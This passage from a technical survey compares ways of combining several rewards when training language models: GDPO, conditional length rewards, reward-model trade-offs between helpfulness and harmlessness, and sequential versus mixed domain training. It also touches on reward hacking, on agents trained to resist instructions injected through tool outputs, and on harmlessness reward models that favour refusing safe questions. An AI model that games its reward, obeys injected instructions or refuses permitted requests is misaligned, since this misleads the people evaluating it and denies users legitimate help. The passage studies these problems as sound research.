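They then made the length reward conditional, so that an answer earned the point for brevity only if it was also correct. Nemotron-Cascade used the same kind of rule for instruction following.

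A hypothetical group of 16 answers helps explain both results. Seven answers are correct and short, one is correct but too long, and eight are wrong but short. The table gives the advantage of each kind of answer before GDPO's final step.

| Method | Correct, short | Correct, too long | Wrong, short |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, equal weights | +1.10 | −0.85 | −0.85 |
| GRPO, length weight 0.25 | +1.02 | +0.53 | −0.96 |
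| GRPO, conditional length reward | +1.06 | +0.06 | −0.94 |
| GDPO, equal weights | +1.22 | −2.78 | −0.72 |
| GDPO, length weight 0.25 | +1.03 | +0.03 | −0.91 |
| GDPO, conditional length reward | +2.07 | +0.11 | −1.82 |

With equal weights, GRPO discourages the long correct answer as much as the wrong ones. GDPO discourages it nearly four times as much as the wrong ones, because almost every other answer in the group is short. The long correct answer gets a positive advantage only if the length weight is below about 0.53 under GRPO or 0.26 under GDPO. Other groups would have other thresholds, but a modest change in the weight can leave the sign of the advantage unchanged. The conditional reward makes the advantage positive under both methods without tuning, because a wrong answer no longer gets any reward for being short.

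The conditional reward raised AIME accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3% under GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% under GDPO. Only the GDPO result was better than the untrained model's 55.4%. Some of the gain came from longer answers, as the share of answers over the length limit rose from 2.1% to 29.2% under GRPO and from 0.2% to 12.3% under GDPO.

Across the five maths benchmarks, GRPO's average accuracy was about 68.3% with either length reward, so its gain on AIME was offset by losses on other benchmarks. GDPO's average rose from 68.9% to 70.3% when the length reward was made conditional. This change also made the reward's weight more useful, because lowering it from 1 to 0.25 then steadily relaxed the length limit under both methods.

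### A third reward

Liu and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model to write code, using a reward for passing tests and a conditional length reward. On all four benchmarks, the model trained with GDPO passed more tests than the one trained with GRPO, by 1.1 to 3.3 points.

GDPO's advantage over GRPO in tests passed disappeared when training also rewarded code that ran without errors. GDPO was ahead by 0.7 points on one benchmark, level on another and very slightly behind on two. It still produced fewer crashes and fewer overlong answers.

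On the CodeContests benchmark, adding the extra reward to GDPO cut the share of programs with errors from 13.2% to 2.5% and barely changed the share of tests passed, which went from 65.8% to 65.6%. On TACO, errors fell from 36.2% to 28.0%, but tests passed also fell, from 48.4% to 45.1%. A program can run without errors and still give wrong outputs, and GDPO puts running without errors and giving correct outputs on the same scale.

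### Reruns by other teams

Two teams also compared GDPO with GRPO in later papers that proposed their own methods. In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) repeated the tool-calling task with a newer version of the benchmark. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained coding models on seven rewards and averaged the share of problems solved across four benchmarks.

| Task | Model size | GRPO | GDPO |
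|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling | 1.5 billion | 32.6% | 33.8% |
| Tool calling | 3 billion | 36.3% | 35.6% |
| Code | 0.5 billion | 26.0% | 26.0% |
| Code | 1.5 billion | 35.6% | 35.4% |
| Code | 3 billion | 43.3% | 43.4% |
| Code | 7 billion | 47.3% | 48.9% |

GDPO was clearly ahead in two of the six comparisons. Both teams had an interest in beating GDPO but no obvious reason to favour GRPO. GDPO therefore seems to be a modest improvement that depends on the task.

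Verma (2026) gives a more negative account in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about training on one or a few GPUs. Four runs with GDPO-style normalisation failed or learned nothing, and Verma recommends making the extra rewards conditional on correctness instead. One person's small runs can't show that GDPO is at fault, but published papers rarely report such failures.

### Rewards that rise and fall together

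Hu, Jing and colleagues find a different fault in GRPO, which is that a reward with a large range can dominate the variance of the summed reward. This variance is the sum of the covariances between every pair of rewards, including each reward with itself. Rewards that tend to rise together increase it, which makes the advantages smaller. The team considers that useful, because two rewards that always agree carry little more information than one. In their example, however, one of three rewards supplies 91% of the variance by itself and is only weakly related to the other two.

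Like GRPO, their method, correlation-normalised GRPO (CorrGRPO), subtracts the group average from the summed reward. It then divides by the square root of the sum of the rewards' correlations, where GRPO uses their covariances. Unlike covariances, correlations do not depend on the scale of the rewards. For two rewards that both vary within the group, the divisor is √(2 + 2ρ), where ρ is their correlation. This is 1.41 if the rewards are uncorrelated and 2 if they are perfectly correlated.

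CorrGRPO does not restore the distinction between earning one reward and earning both, which GDPO was designed to restore. In the two-answer example, totals of 0 and 1 give advantages of ±0.5, and so do totals of 0 and 2, because the two rewards agree perfectly and the divisor is 2. Liu and colleagues think that an answer with both rewards should be reinforced more strongly, while Hu, Jing and colleagues treat the second reward as largely a repeat of the first.

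That is reasonable for code, because a program must run to pass its tests, but less so for accuracy and brevity, whose rewards may correlate by chance in a small group of answers. With only two answers, for example, any two rewards that both vary have a correlation of exactly 1 or −1.

Hu, Jing and colleagues show that their method multiplies all of a prompt's GRPO advantages by the same positive number. This changes how much each prompt counts in the batch but not which of its answers the update favours, so a reward with a large range still dominates that choice.

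The reported gains are nonetheless larger than GDPO's. On code, the average share of problems solved rose by 0.8 to 4.2 points over GRPO. Much of the largest gain came from one benchmark of 228 problems, where the 7-billion-parameter model solved 55 instead of 36. The team also trained agents to complete tasks while resisting malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs. Without an attack, the 3-billion-parameter agent completed 95% of tasks instead of 52%, but there were only 21 such tasks. Using the correlation-based divisor in GDPO's final step lowered the average on code from 48.9% to 48.2%.

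### Rewards the policy has nearly mastered

GDPO can also go wrong, by letting a goal the policy has almost mastered outweigh one it has not. In the invented group of 16, when 15 answers are short, length contributes −3.75 to the advantage of the one long answer. That answer does break the length limit, but with a noisier reward, dividing by the standard deviation would magnify accidental differences between nearly equal scores. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, prove that when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the minimum error in a prompt's estimated gradient is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards.

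Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, keep GDPO's separate normalisation but multiply each reward's weight by

(1 − s)^γ

where s is the reward's average over the batch, as a fraction of its possible range, and γ sets how sharply the weight falls. With γ = 0 the method is GDPO. If the whole batch looks like the invented group, s is 0.94 for length and 0.5 for accuracy. With γ = 0.75, accuracy then counts 4.8 times as much as length, and the long correct answer's advantage changes from −2.78 to +0.11.

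The rule assumes that a reward below its maximum can still rise, so a reward with a large weight keeps it even if the policy can't raise that reward any further.

Stage-aware weighting (SAW), from He and colleagues, uses a different statistic, the coefficient of variation, which is a reward's standard deviation over the batch divided by its average. For a yes-or-no reward that a share p of answers earn, this is √((1 − p)/p), so it also shrinks as more answers earn the reward. In the invented group, SAW makes accuracy count 3.9 times as much as length and gives the long correct answer an advantage of zero, so the two rules behave similarly in this case. SAW can also set the weights in an ordinary GRPO sum.

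An automatic rule helps because developers may not know in advance which reward will be easier to learn. The length reward improved first in Liu and colleagues' maths runs, but in He and colleagues' tool-calling run, the format reward stayed near zero while correctness rose, and correctness levelled off after 25 to 30 steps.

SAW improved tool calling only slightly, by 0.1 to 1.0 points over the same algorithm without it. On summaries, it raised the combined score for quality and conciseness from 18.2 to 18.8 out of 20 under GRPO, and from 18.8 to 19.1 under GDPO. The same language model scored the summaries in training and in the final test, so reward hacking would not show up in these figures. SAW added less than 3% to the time per step, whereas a method that compares the rewards' gradients added 159% to 189%.

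Wang, Chen and colleagues' method was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 maths comparisons, with one training run for each configuration. They also repeated one test, on a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, to get two or three runs per method. The length reward in this test began to fall at 1,024 tokens and reached zero at 2,048. The average in the table covers four maths benchmarks.

| Training | AIME | MATH500 | Average | Tokens per answer |
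|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 50.0% | 60.0% | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GDPO | 22.2% | 70.9% | 42.6% (±1.0) | 487 |
| Stage-aware weighting | 25.6% | 75.1% | 47.4% (±1.7) | 855 |
| Saturation-aware, γ = 0.75 | 28.3% | 77.0% | 49.9% (±2.1) | 856 |

Both rules did better than GDPO, but the gap between them is about the size of the variation between runs. Two other methods from 2026, DVAO and GD²PO, scored below GDPO. The test isn't a fair comparison for GRPO, because the GRPO runs also had a format reward and a KL penalty.

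On AIME, every trained policy scored more than 20 points below the untrained model, a drop that the averages do not show. Hard problems often need long answers, and better weighting recovered only a few of the points lost to the length reward.

Wang, Chen and colleagues also corrupted the length reward by setting it to zero for a fixed share of answers. At 10%, accuracy changed by less than half a point under every method. At 30%, GDPO lost 5.9 points, about half of what training had gained, and DVAO lost 10.2, nearly all of its gain. SAW and the saturation-aware rule lost between 2.1 and 2.7 points. These are single runs, but they suggest that lowering the weight of a nearly mastered reward also limits the harm when that reward is unreliable.

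### Would fixed weights do as well?

The saturation-aware rule raises accuracy by relaxing the length limit. As γ rose from 0 to 1, the average correctness reward on Wang, Chen and colleagues' own evaluation problems rose from 0.448 to 0.540, while the average length reward fell from 0.997 to 0.899. GDPO with a smaller fixed weight on length might have produced the same trade-off. Neither Wang, Chen and colleagues nor He and colleagues report that comparison, so their results do not establish that the weights have to change during training. Kurin and colleagues, and Xin and colleagues, raised the same objection to earlier multi-task methods.

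Liu and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model with four different weights on the length reward and report that GDPO balanced accuracy and length better than GRPO at every weight.

None of these experiments used a language model with more than 8 billion parameters, and most combined only two or three rewards, apart from the one with seven coding rewards. In each paper, the team's own method beat its rivals in most tests. The size of the advantage also varied widely between papers. SAW beat GDPO by at most one point in the SAW paper's tool-calling tests, but by nearly five points in Wang, Chen and colleagues' maths test.

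Other 2026 work avoids a combined score. SMOPD, for example, trains a specialist for each reward and then merges them. For a developer who wants to keep one score, the conditional reward is probably the first thing to try. It needs one extra line in the reward function and no extra computing time, and it worked best with GDPO. But it requires a goal that clearly comes first and a reliable way to tell whether an answer has met it.

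## Experiments on reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness

A rule can check accuracy or length, but helpfulness and harmlessness both need a learned score. Developers can train one reward model on comparisons for both goals or a separate one for each. Separate models take more memory and their scores have to be combined, but developers can adjust the weight on each score after training the reward models. With a single model, the training data fixes the trade-off between the two goals.

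### One reward model or two

Bai and colleagues showed in 2022 that a single reward model could learn both helpfulness and harmlessness. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) measured what a reward model loses by learning both. They took six language models of at most 1.7 billion parameters, three from the GPT-2 family and three from SmolLM2, and trained separate versions of each on Bai and colleagues' helpfulness comparisons, their harmlessness comparisons, and both together. They used three random seeds for each pairing of model and training data, and tested the resulting 54 reward models on 17 helpfulness tasks and eight harmlessness tasks.

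The table shows average accuracy on five of these tasks. In each, the reward model has to pick the better of two answers, so guessing would score 50%.

| Task | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a dangerous request | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |
| Refuse an unsafe question (XSTest) | 11.5% | 98.7% | 86.1% |
| Answer a safe question that sounds unsafe (XSTest) | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |
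| Pick the better general answer (AlpacaEval, easy) | 87.4% | 17.8% | 88.4% |
| Reject an answer to a similar but different instruction (LLMBar) | 23.5% | 74.3% | 21.4% |

The mixed reward models, trained on both goals, averaged 50.3% on the 17 helpfulness tasks, close to the helpfulness-only models' 51.3%, though they scored lower on 11 of the tasks. On six of the eight harmlessness tasks, the mixed models scored 12 to 58 points below the harmlessness-only models. On the other two, which reward answering a safe question, they scored far above the harmlessness-only models but 27 and 34 points below the helpfulness-only ones.

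Small networks may lack the capacity to learn both goals. In the SmolLM2 family, the mixed models averaged 18.6 points below the harmlessness-only models on the harmlessness tasks at 135 million parameters, 8.3 points below at 360 million and 0.4 below at 1.7 billion. The GPT-2 models showed no such trend, so this is weak evidence, but many developers use reward models far larger than any of these.

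Even when the mixed reward models ranked two answers correctly, their scores tended to be closer to zero. Smaller gaps between scores weaken the training signal, much as a larger KL penalty would.

Tanwar and Atanasova conclude from the LLMBar result that harmlessness training makes reward models more robust to misleading answers. But the result could also arise if the harmlessness-only models generally give lower scores to answers that look helpful, because the wrong answers in this test look more helpful than the right ones. These models also scored the worse answer higher in more than 80% of the easy AlpacaEval pairs.

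### Switching neurons off

Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the neurons responsible for each goal. For each single-goal reward model, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on that goal's comparisons and set those activations to zero. The harmlessness-only models lost about 12 points on harmlessness tasks and gained slightly on helpfulness tasks. The helpfulness-only models lost about 7 points on helpfulness tasks and gained about 5 on harmlessness tasks.

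They infer that neurons serving one goal suppress the other. But damaging a network also makes its choices more random, which raises any score below 50% on a two-answer task. In the harmlessness-only models, accuracy rose from 5.8% to 32.8% on safe XSTest questions and fell from 98.7% to 71.2% on unsafe ones. Accuracy moved towards 50% on nearly all the two-answer tasks, so the gains do not show that the neurons were suppressing the other goal.

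About half of the selected neurons were the same for both goals, compared with 30% for randomly chosen sets. Switching off these shared neurons in the mixed models lowered scores by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons specific to one goal lowered them by at most 1.2 points.

A further experiment copied the shared neurons' activations from each single-goal model into the mixed one. A task scored +1 if both copies moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if in opposite directions. The average was −0.5 on harmlessness tasks, compared with about +0.4 for random neurons, which is better evidence that the two goals compete for the same neurons. On helpfulness tasks the average was close to zero, which fits the small loss in accuracy there.

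### Rankings of public reward models

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found some earlier evidence of a trade-off using *RMB*, a benchmark covering 37 kinds of request for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness. They tested 19 models, including general language models acting as judges. Among the top ten, the correlation between the helpfulness and harmlessness rankings was −0.57, so models that ranked high on one goal tended to rank lower on the other.

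This is weaker evidence than it appears. With ten models, a correlation at least that strong in either direction would arise by chance about 9% of the time. Choosing the ten best overall also lowers the correlation, because a model that is mediocre on one goal makes the list only if it is strong on the other. Across all 19 models, the correlation between the rankings by average score on each goal is about +0.67. Reward models that are better at one goal therefore tend to be better at the other, although the best at one is often not the best at both.

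### Combining two learned scores

Developers who keep two reward models need to combine the scores into a single reward. Researchers proposed several alternatives to a plain weighted sum in 2023 and 2024.

Meta's Llama 2 (Touvron and colleagues, 2023) switched between the scores, both of which ran from 0 to 1:

reward = safety score, if the prompt is marked as risky or the safety score is below 0.15
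reward = helpfulness score, otherwise

This method has no weights to set, but it never trades one goal against the other. In the earlier household cleaners example, dividing the scores by ten gives the full details 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, the warning 0.6 for both, and the refusal 0.1 for helpfulness and 0.9 for safety. The warning never gets the highest reward. If the prompt is marked as risky, the refusal does. Otherwise, the full details do, because their safety score of 0.2 is above the threshold.

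*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) treats harm as a limit. A cost model gives harmful answers positive scores and safe ones negative scores. Its zero point has a meaning because it learns from labels marking each answer as safe or unsafe, as well as from comparisons. The policy then maximises

average helpfulness − β × KL, subject to average cost ≤ 0

In practice, training maximises helpfulness − λ × cost, with the same KL penalty. The multiplier λ rises while the average cost is above zero and falls while it is below zero. At λ = 1, the two scores count equally, and at λ = 10, cost has 91% of the weight.

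A limit on the average cost still permits some harmful answers. Suppose the cost in the cleaners example is 5 minus the original harmlessness score, which gives 3 for the full details, −1 for the warning and −4 for the refusal. Ignoring the KL penalty, the best policy gives the warning 75% of the time and the full details 25% of the time, for an average cost of exactly zero.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, aimed at reward hacking. Each score is useful only up to some level θ, beyond which raising it further makes answers worse. Their method holds each score near its own θ by adjusting its weight. In its simplest form, the rule is

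new weight = old weight + step size × (θ − average score)

Each score's weight increases when the score is below its threshold and decreases when it is above. The developer needs some outside measure of quality to find the thresholds.

*Optimizing Language Models with Fair and Stable Reward Composition in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead moves weight towards whichever reward is lowest. Its method, Fast RL, multiplies each reward's weight by e^(−s × score), where s is a step size, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If s is 0.1 and two equally weighted rewards stay at 2 and 1, the lower one's weight grows from 50% to 73% in ten steps.

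Experiments on a small dialogue model compared Fast RL with the thresholds method, using automatic measures of text quality as rewards. The thresholds method worked well with two rewards but became unstable with three, while Fast RL remained stable with four.

Fast RL improved helpfulness and harmlessness only slightly over fixed equal weights. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, it raised average helpfulness from 1.82 to 1.91 and the share of safe answers from 44.3% to 44.9%. GPT-4 rated Fast RL's answers better than the starting model's on 20.5% of prompts, compared with 17.0% for fixed weights, and rated most of the rest as ties.

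Comparing rewards in this way also requires a common zero point, which Bradley–Terry scores lack. Adding 5 to the lower reward in the example would give the other reward 98% of the weight after ten steps. Li and colleagues allow each weight to be corrected manually, which brings back some of the tuning the rule was meant to avoid.

### Rescaling the gradients

*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines the gradients of the two goals instead of their scores. Its method, GAPO, builds on the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) from 2012. MGDA looks for the weights, adding up to 1, that make the weighted sum of the gradients as short as possible. Unless that sum is zero, a small enough step along it improves every goal. When every goal has some weight, the step improves them all by the same amount.

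Equal progress is a drawback when one goal is nearly met and its gradient is small, because MGDA then slows progress on the other goal to match. GAPO divides each gradient by its length raised to a power p, which is 1 or 2, and then finds the shortest combination of the results. The table shows the effect on two perpendicular gradients of lengths 1 and 3.

| Method | Weights on the original gradients | Progress on the two goals |
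|---|---|---|
| MGDA | 90:10 | 1:1 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 75:25 | 1:3 |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 50:50 | 1:9 |
| Plain equal weights | 50:50 | 1:9 |

Like PCGrad, GAPO in effect chooses new weights at every step. With two goals and p = 1, the calculation is trivial because the two gradients have equal length, so their shortest combination is always half of each. Li and colleagues save memory by calculating the weights from the gradients of the policy's last layer only.

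They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with PPO, using the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. The table gives average scores on about 8,200 test prompts from the same dataset. Harmlessness is the cost model's score with the sign reversed.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% |
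| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4% |
| Fast RL | 6.93 | 6.08 | 79.8% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.2% |

Training for helpfulness or harmlessness alone made the policy much worse at the other, and the harmlessness-only policy refused most prompts. GAPO with p = 1 achieved 72% of the helpfulness-only policy's gain in helpfulness and 54% of the harmlessness-only policy's gain in harmlessness.

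On prompts from Bai and colleagues' dataset, which was not used in this training, GAPO scored 12.56 for helpfulness, while the policy trained only for helpfulness scored 9.44. Fast RL and MGDA also beat that policy. It may have learned tricks from training on one score that did not carry over to new prompts.

Safe RLHF's poor result reflects its settings more than the method. The starting model's average cost was already below the limit of zero, although 31% of its answers were harmful. λ could therefore fall, leaving little pressure to reduce harm further. A stricter limit would have forced a reduction, but Li and colleagues did not use one.

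The main results don't include a plain sum with equal weights, which would be the most useful comparison. Li and colleagues did compare plain sums with a version of GAPO that lets the user set the weights, giving helpfulness a weight of 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%. This version of GAPO did better in most cases at 40% and 60%, and slightly worse at 20% and 80%. These results are hard to interpret because GAPO's weights apply to gradients of equal length and the plain sum's apply to the scores, so a 40% weight does not mean the same thing in both.

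The final update rule in the appendix applies GAPO's weights to the original gradients without dividing them by their lengths. For two goals and p = 1, this rule gives the plain sum with equal weights. The omission may be a misprint, since the main text does divide by the lengths.

The scores in the table came from the same reward models used to train the policies, so they could hide reward hacking. Li and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o compare answers to 129 ordinary questions and 83 provocative ones. It rated GAPO with p = 1 well above p = 2, although the reward models had scored the two almost equally. It also rated p = 1 above Safe RLHF on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

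One of the paper's examples shows that a high helpfulness score does not guarantee a correct answer. When asked for the surface area of a 20-sided die with 1-inch edges, the p = 1 policy chose the right formula but gave 43.3 square inches instead of about 8.7.

Chen and colleagues also tested their reward-free gradient method on helpfulness and harmlessness, comparing it with a weighted sum of losses and one other method on four small models. GPT-5.1 judged the answers and gave priority to harmlessness. When helpfulness had 80% of the weight, the new method won 53% to 77% of the comparisons. At equal weights, it won more than half of them in only five of the eight match-ups. The percentages are consistent with a test of 83 questions, so a win rate below about 61% is hard to distinguish from an even split.

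### How much of the conflict is in the data

Helpfulness and harmlessness inevitably conflict to some degree when a request is dangerous, but refusing a safe question prevents no harm. On safe questions, a reward model that measured only harm should therefore score a good answer and a refusal about equally, and would rank the answer higher about half the time.

The harmlessness-only models in Tanwar and Atanasova's experiment picked it 5.8% of the time. They had learned something close to "prefer the refusal", probably because of their training data. Workers were trying to provoke bad behaviour in Bai and colleagues' harmlessness conversations, so a refusal was usually the safer of the two answers, and the reward models saw few cases in which refusing was a mistake.

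On XSTest, the gaps in accuracy between the helpfulness-only and harmlessness-only models mean that they disagreed on at least 87% of pairs for unsafe questions and at least 86% for safe questions, where the goals hardly conflict. The measured conflict was therefore almost as large on safe questions as on unsafe ones. XSTest's safe questions sound dangerous, so the figure for everyday questions could be lower.

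If the harmlessness score rewards refusals as such, giving it more weight produces more refusals of safe questions under every rule for combining the scores, whether a developer, a multiplier or a gradient calculation sets the weight. Llama 2's switch would be especially affected, because it uses only the safety score on prompts marked as risky.

Better labels could remove some of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues designed their benchmark so that when two answers are equally harmless, the one that offers more guidance scores higher. A developer could label training comparisons in the same way and add safe questions where refusing counts as the worse answer.

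Labelling the same pairs of answers for both goals also helps, as in the Safe RLHF dataset. If each goal has its own kind of conversation, a reward model can't easily separate the goal from the type of prompt. With shared pairs, a developer can also count how often the labels disagree before training anything. Chen and colleagues did this for quality and brevity in about 93,000 pairs of summaries. The better summary was the longer one in 60% of pairs, only slightly more than the 50% expected if the two labels were unrelated.

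None of these experiments retrained the same reward models on corrected labels, which would directly separate the two sources of conflict. Until one does, a developer whose safety score lowers helpfulness should check how the safety reward model scores refusals of harmless questions before changing the reward weights.

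## Experiments comparing sequential and mixed training

Several teams have compared training on domains one after another with mixing them in every batch, keeping the model and data fixed. Models trained either way often perform worse than separate specialists, but the gap varies widely between sets of domains. In theory, a large enough network could match a specialist in every domain under either schedule.

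These experiments change the prompts along with the rewards, so they measure interference between whole domains and do not isolate the effect of two rewards conflicting on the same answer.

### Maths and chat, one after the other

Cai and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B using a correctness reward on about 8,500 maths problems and a reward model on about 7,500 chat prompts. Each schedule in the table made two passes through the data for each domain it used. The scores are averages over three maths benchmarks and three chat benchmarks.

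| Training | Maths | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Maths only | 61.3 | 3.3 |
| Chat only | 54.8 | 47.9 |
| Maths, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 |
| Chat, then maths | 60.4 | 41.0 |
| Mixed, half of each | 58.9 | 38.0 |

Both sequences caused forgetting. The chat score fell from 47.9 to 41.0 when maths training followed, and the maths score fell from 61.3 to 60.0 when chat training followed. Cai and colleagues conclude that forgetting is much worse when chat comes first. On Qwen this depends on the scale, because the two specialists differ by 44.6 points on chat and only 6.5 on maths. The loss is about 15% of that gap for chat and 20% for maths. The case is much clearer on Llama-3.1-8B, where chat training alone gave a chat score of 29.2 and adding maths afterwards reduced it to −0.1. (One of the chat benchmarks runs from −100 to 100.)

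Training in sequence also reduced how much the model learned in the later stage, an effect Cai and colleagues call rigidity. The model's chat score was 9.6 points lower when chat training followed maths than when it was trained on chat alone. They report a gap of 1.3 points in maths when maths followed chat, but their scores give 0.9, and all of it comes from AIME. The model trained on chat first did slightly better than the maths specialist on the other two maths tests. On AIME it got 13 of 120 attempts right and the specialist got 18, so the evidence that chat training holds back maths is weak.

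The length of each stage mattered more than the order. After four passes through the chat data and then two through the maths data, the model scored 61.6 on maths and 47.2 on chat, almost level with both specialists in the table. Doubling the maths stage to four passes brought the chat score back down to 40.3.

### The entropy explanation

Cai and colleagues explain rigidity in terms of entropy, which measures how varied the model's choices are. At each token, entropy is the sum of −p log p over all possible next tokens, where p is a token's probability. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, and a 99:1 split gives 0.06. A policy with very low entropy writes few different answers, so there are few alternatives for training to reinforce.

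Entropy usually fell during maths training and rose during chat training. A model trained on maths first therefore started the chat stage with less varied answers than a fresh model and improved less, while a model trained on chat first started maths with more varied answers. Cai and colleagues recommend training first on the domains that keep entropy high.

That advice worked on Qwen, where training on chat first gave the better average over all 11 benchmarks, 42.0 against 39.7. It failed on Llama, where maths first scored higher, 27.9 against 21.5. *Omni-Thinker* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports the same changes in entropy on another Qwen2.5 model but recommends the opposite order, with maths and code first and creative writing last. Entropy may well explain why a later stage learns less, but it is little help in predicting how much an earlier skill will suffer. A developer choosing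 an order has to weigh both effects.

### Mixed batches and gradient surgery

The evenly mixed run did worse than both specialists. Changing the proportions did not fix this, since even a model trained on a 90% maths mixture scored lower on maths than one trained on maths alone. Nearly all of the chat shortfall came from AlpacaEval, where the mixed model scored 26.2 and the chat specialist 57.2. Of the other two chat tests, the mixed model beat the chat specialist by 2.4 points on one and trailed it by 1.0 on the other.

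Cai and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the frequent conflicts they measured between the maths and chat gradients. The gradients also differed in size, and they conflicted more in some modules (the attention and feed-forward blocks in each layer of the network) than in others.

Modular Gradient Surgery applies PCGrad, which removes the conflicting part of each gradient, to each module separately. Suppose the inner product of the two gradients is −0.5 in one module and +0.6 in another. The total is +0.1, so ordinary PCGrad detects no conflict and changes nothing, while the modular version corrects the first module. If the inner products were −0.6 and +0.5, ordinary PCGrad would alter both modules, including the one where the gradients agree.

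Modular Gradient Surgery raised the average over 11 benchmarks by 4.3 points on Llama and 4.5 on Qwen, compared with plain mixing. On Qwen it scored 60.0 on maths, close to the maths specialist, and 50.6 on chat, above the chat specialist. Applying the projections took about 163 seconds of a 30-hour run, but the method must also store a gradient for each domain.

The gains are less general than the averages suggest. AlpacaEval accounts for two thirds of the improvement on Qwen. Applying ordinary PCGrad to the whole network came within 0.1 points of the modular version on Llama and 0.7 on Qwen, so working module by module added little. When Cai and colleagues added instruction following as a third domain, the gain over plain mixing was 5.3 points on Llama but only 0.4 on Qwen.

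Another team has since tested gradient surgery on a mixture of maths, code, instruction following and chat. In *One Step, One Lead*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that it raised the average score of a 30-billion-parameter model from 43.0 to 45.6 but lowered that of an 8-billion-parameter model from 35.1 to 32.7. Most of the loss was in code, where the score fell from 21.2 to 8.8. On the smaller model, plain GRPO with a weak KL penalty scored 37.0, and Lin and colleagues' own method scored 37.4. Neither team reports repeated training runs for these comparisons.

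### Six orders and a mixture

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on three domains in all six possible orders and on a mixture of the three. They used 5,000 problems per domain, all with answers that a rule could check. The table gives accuracy in percent for maths, science and logic puzzles about who is lying.

| Training | Maths | Science | Logic | Average |
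|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate specialists | 82.8 | 38.3 | 88.1 | 69.7 |
| Logic, maths, science | 84.0 | 36.7 | 87.3 | 70.0 |
| Maths, logic, science | 82.6 | 35.9 | 83.0 | 67.1 |
| Maths, science, logic | 82.8 | 38.0 | 75.9 | 65.6 |
| Logic, science, maths | 77.0 | 29.3 | 81.7 | 62.7 |
| Science, logic, maths | 78.0 | 30.4 | 76.2 | 61.5 |
| Science, maths, logic | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 | 56.3 |
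| Mixed | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 | 71.9 |

The three orders that put maths before science beat the three that put science first. The same was true when Yang and colleagues replaced the logic problems with a varied set of puzzles. In that experiment, the orders averaged between 41.4% and 47.0%, while the mixture averaged 47.7% and the specialists 47.1%.

Forgetting explains only part of this. Maths scores were lowest in the two orders where maths came last, with no later training to erase what the model had learned. Science training seems to have left the model less able to learn maths afterwards, which resembles the rigidity that Cai and colleagues found in chat.

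When Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on maths, its score on the science test GPQA fell from 38.3% to 25.4%. Some of this drop may have come from the model failing to choose an answer, rather than from lost knowledge of science. GPQA is multiple choice with four options, so guessing would score 25%, but the untrained model scored about 10%, presumably because it often failed to name an option. Maths problems rarely ask for a letter, so training on them may have weakened the model's habit of giving one.

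The mixture had the best average in both experiments, although it scored two to three points below the maths specialist on maths. Its lead over the logic specialist is less certain than it looks, because scores evidently depend on how the model is tested. A logic-only run scored 97.7% on the logic test at the end of training, while the specialist scored 88.1% in the final evaluation.

### Choosing an order from measured transfer

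Trying every order soon takes too much compute, since four domains have 24 possible orders and six have 720. Li and colleagues therefore tried to predict the best one. They trained a model on each task alone and recorded the factor by which this changed its accuracy on each of the others. They then assumed that each stage brings its own task up to the accuracy it would reach if trained alone, and that every later stage multiplies that accuracy by the recorded factor. For example, if two later stages had factors of 0.95 and 0.9, the model would keep 85.5% of its peak accuracy on the earlier task.

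The predicted best order was code, maths, question answering, then creative writing. Training in this order beat mixed training by 6.2% on average, with each prompt used once under both schedules. Accuracy on general questions was 52.2% with sequential training and 48.8% with mixed training.

The same order did less well on a different model. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (Ding, Xiong and Yang, 2026) reports using it to train Qwen3-4B-Thinking, with new data for code and writing. Sequential training averaged 64.2 and mixed training 65.6. Each schedule was run only once, so a difference this small could be due to chance, but the results give no evidence that the order's benefit carries over. A developer would have to measure transfer again for each starting model.

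In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to negotiate on a user's behalf in six settings, including dividing items, agreeing on a price and scheduling a meeting. The reward, from 0 to 1, measured how good the final deal was for the user. Training in one setting sometimes greatly improved the score in another. Training on haggling over second-hand goods (Craigslist) raised the score in a simulated marketplace from 0.17 to 0.49, but training on scheduling meetings (Calendar) halved the Craigslist score.

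They used these results to design a training order based on three principles. Calendar came first so that it could not damage skills learned later, Craigslist and the marketplace were adjacent, and Job Interview came last because training on other skills tended to erase it. For comparison, they also ran one random order and one that deliberately broke these principles.

| Setting | Separate specialists | Transfer-aware order | Random order | Adverse order |
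|---|---|---|---|---|
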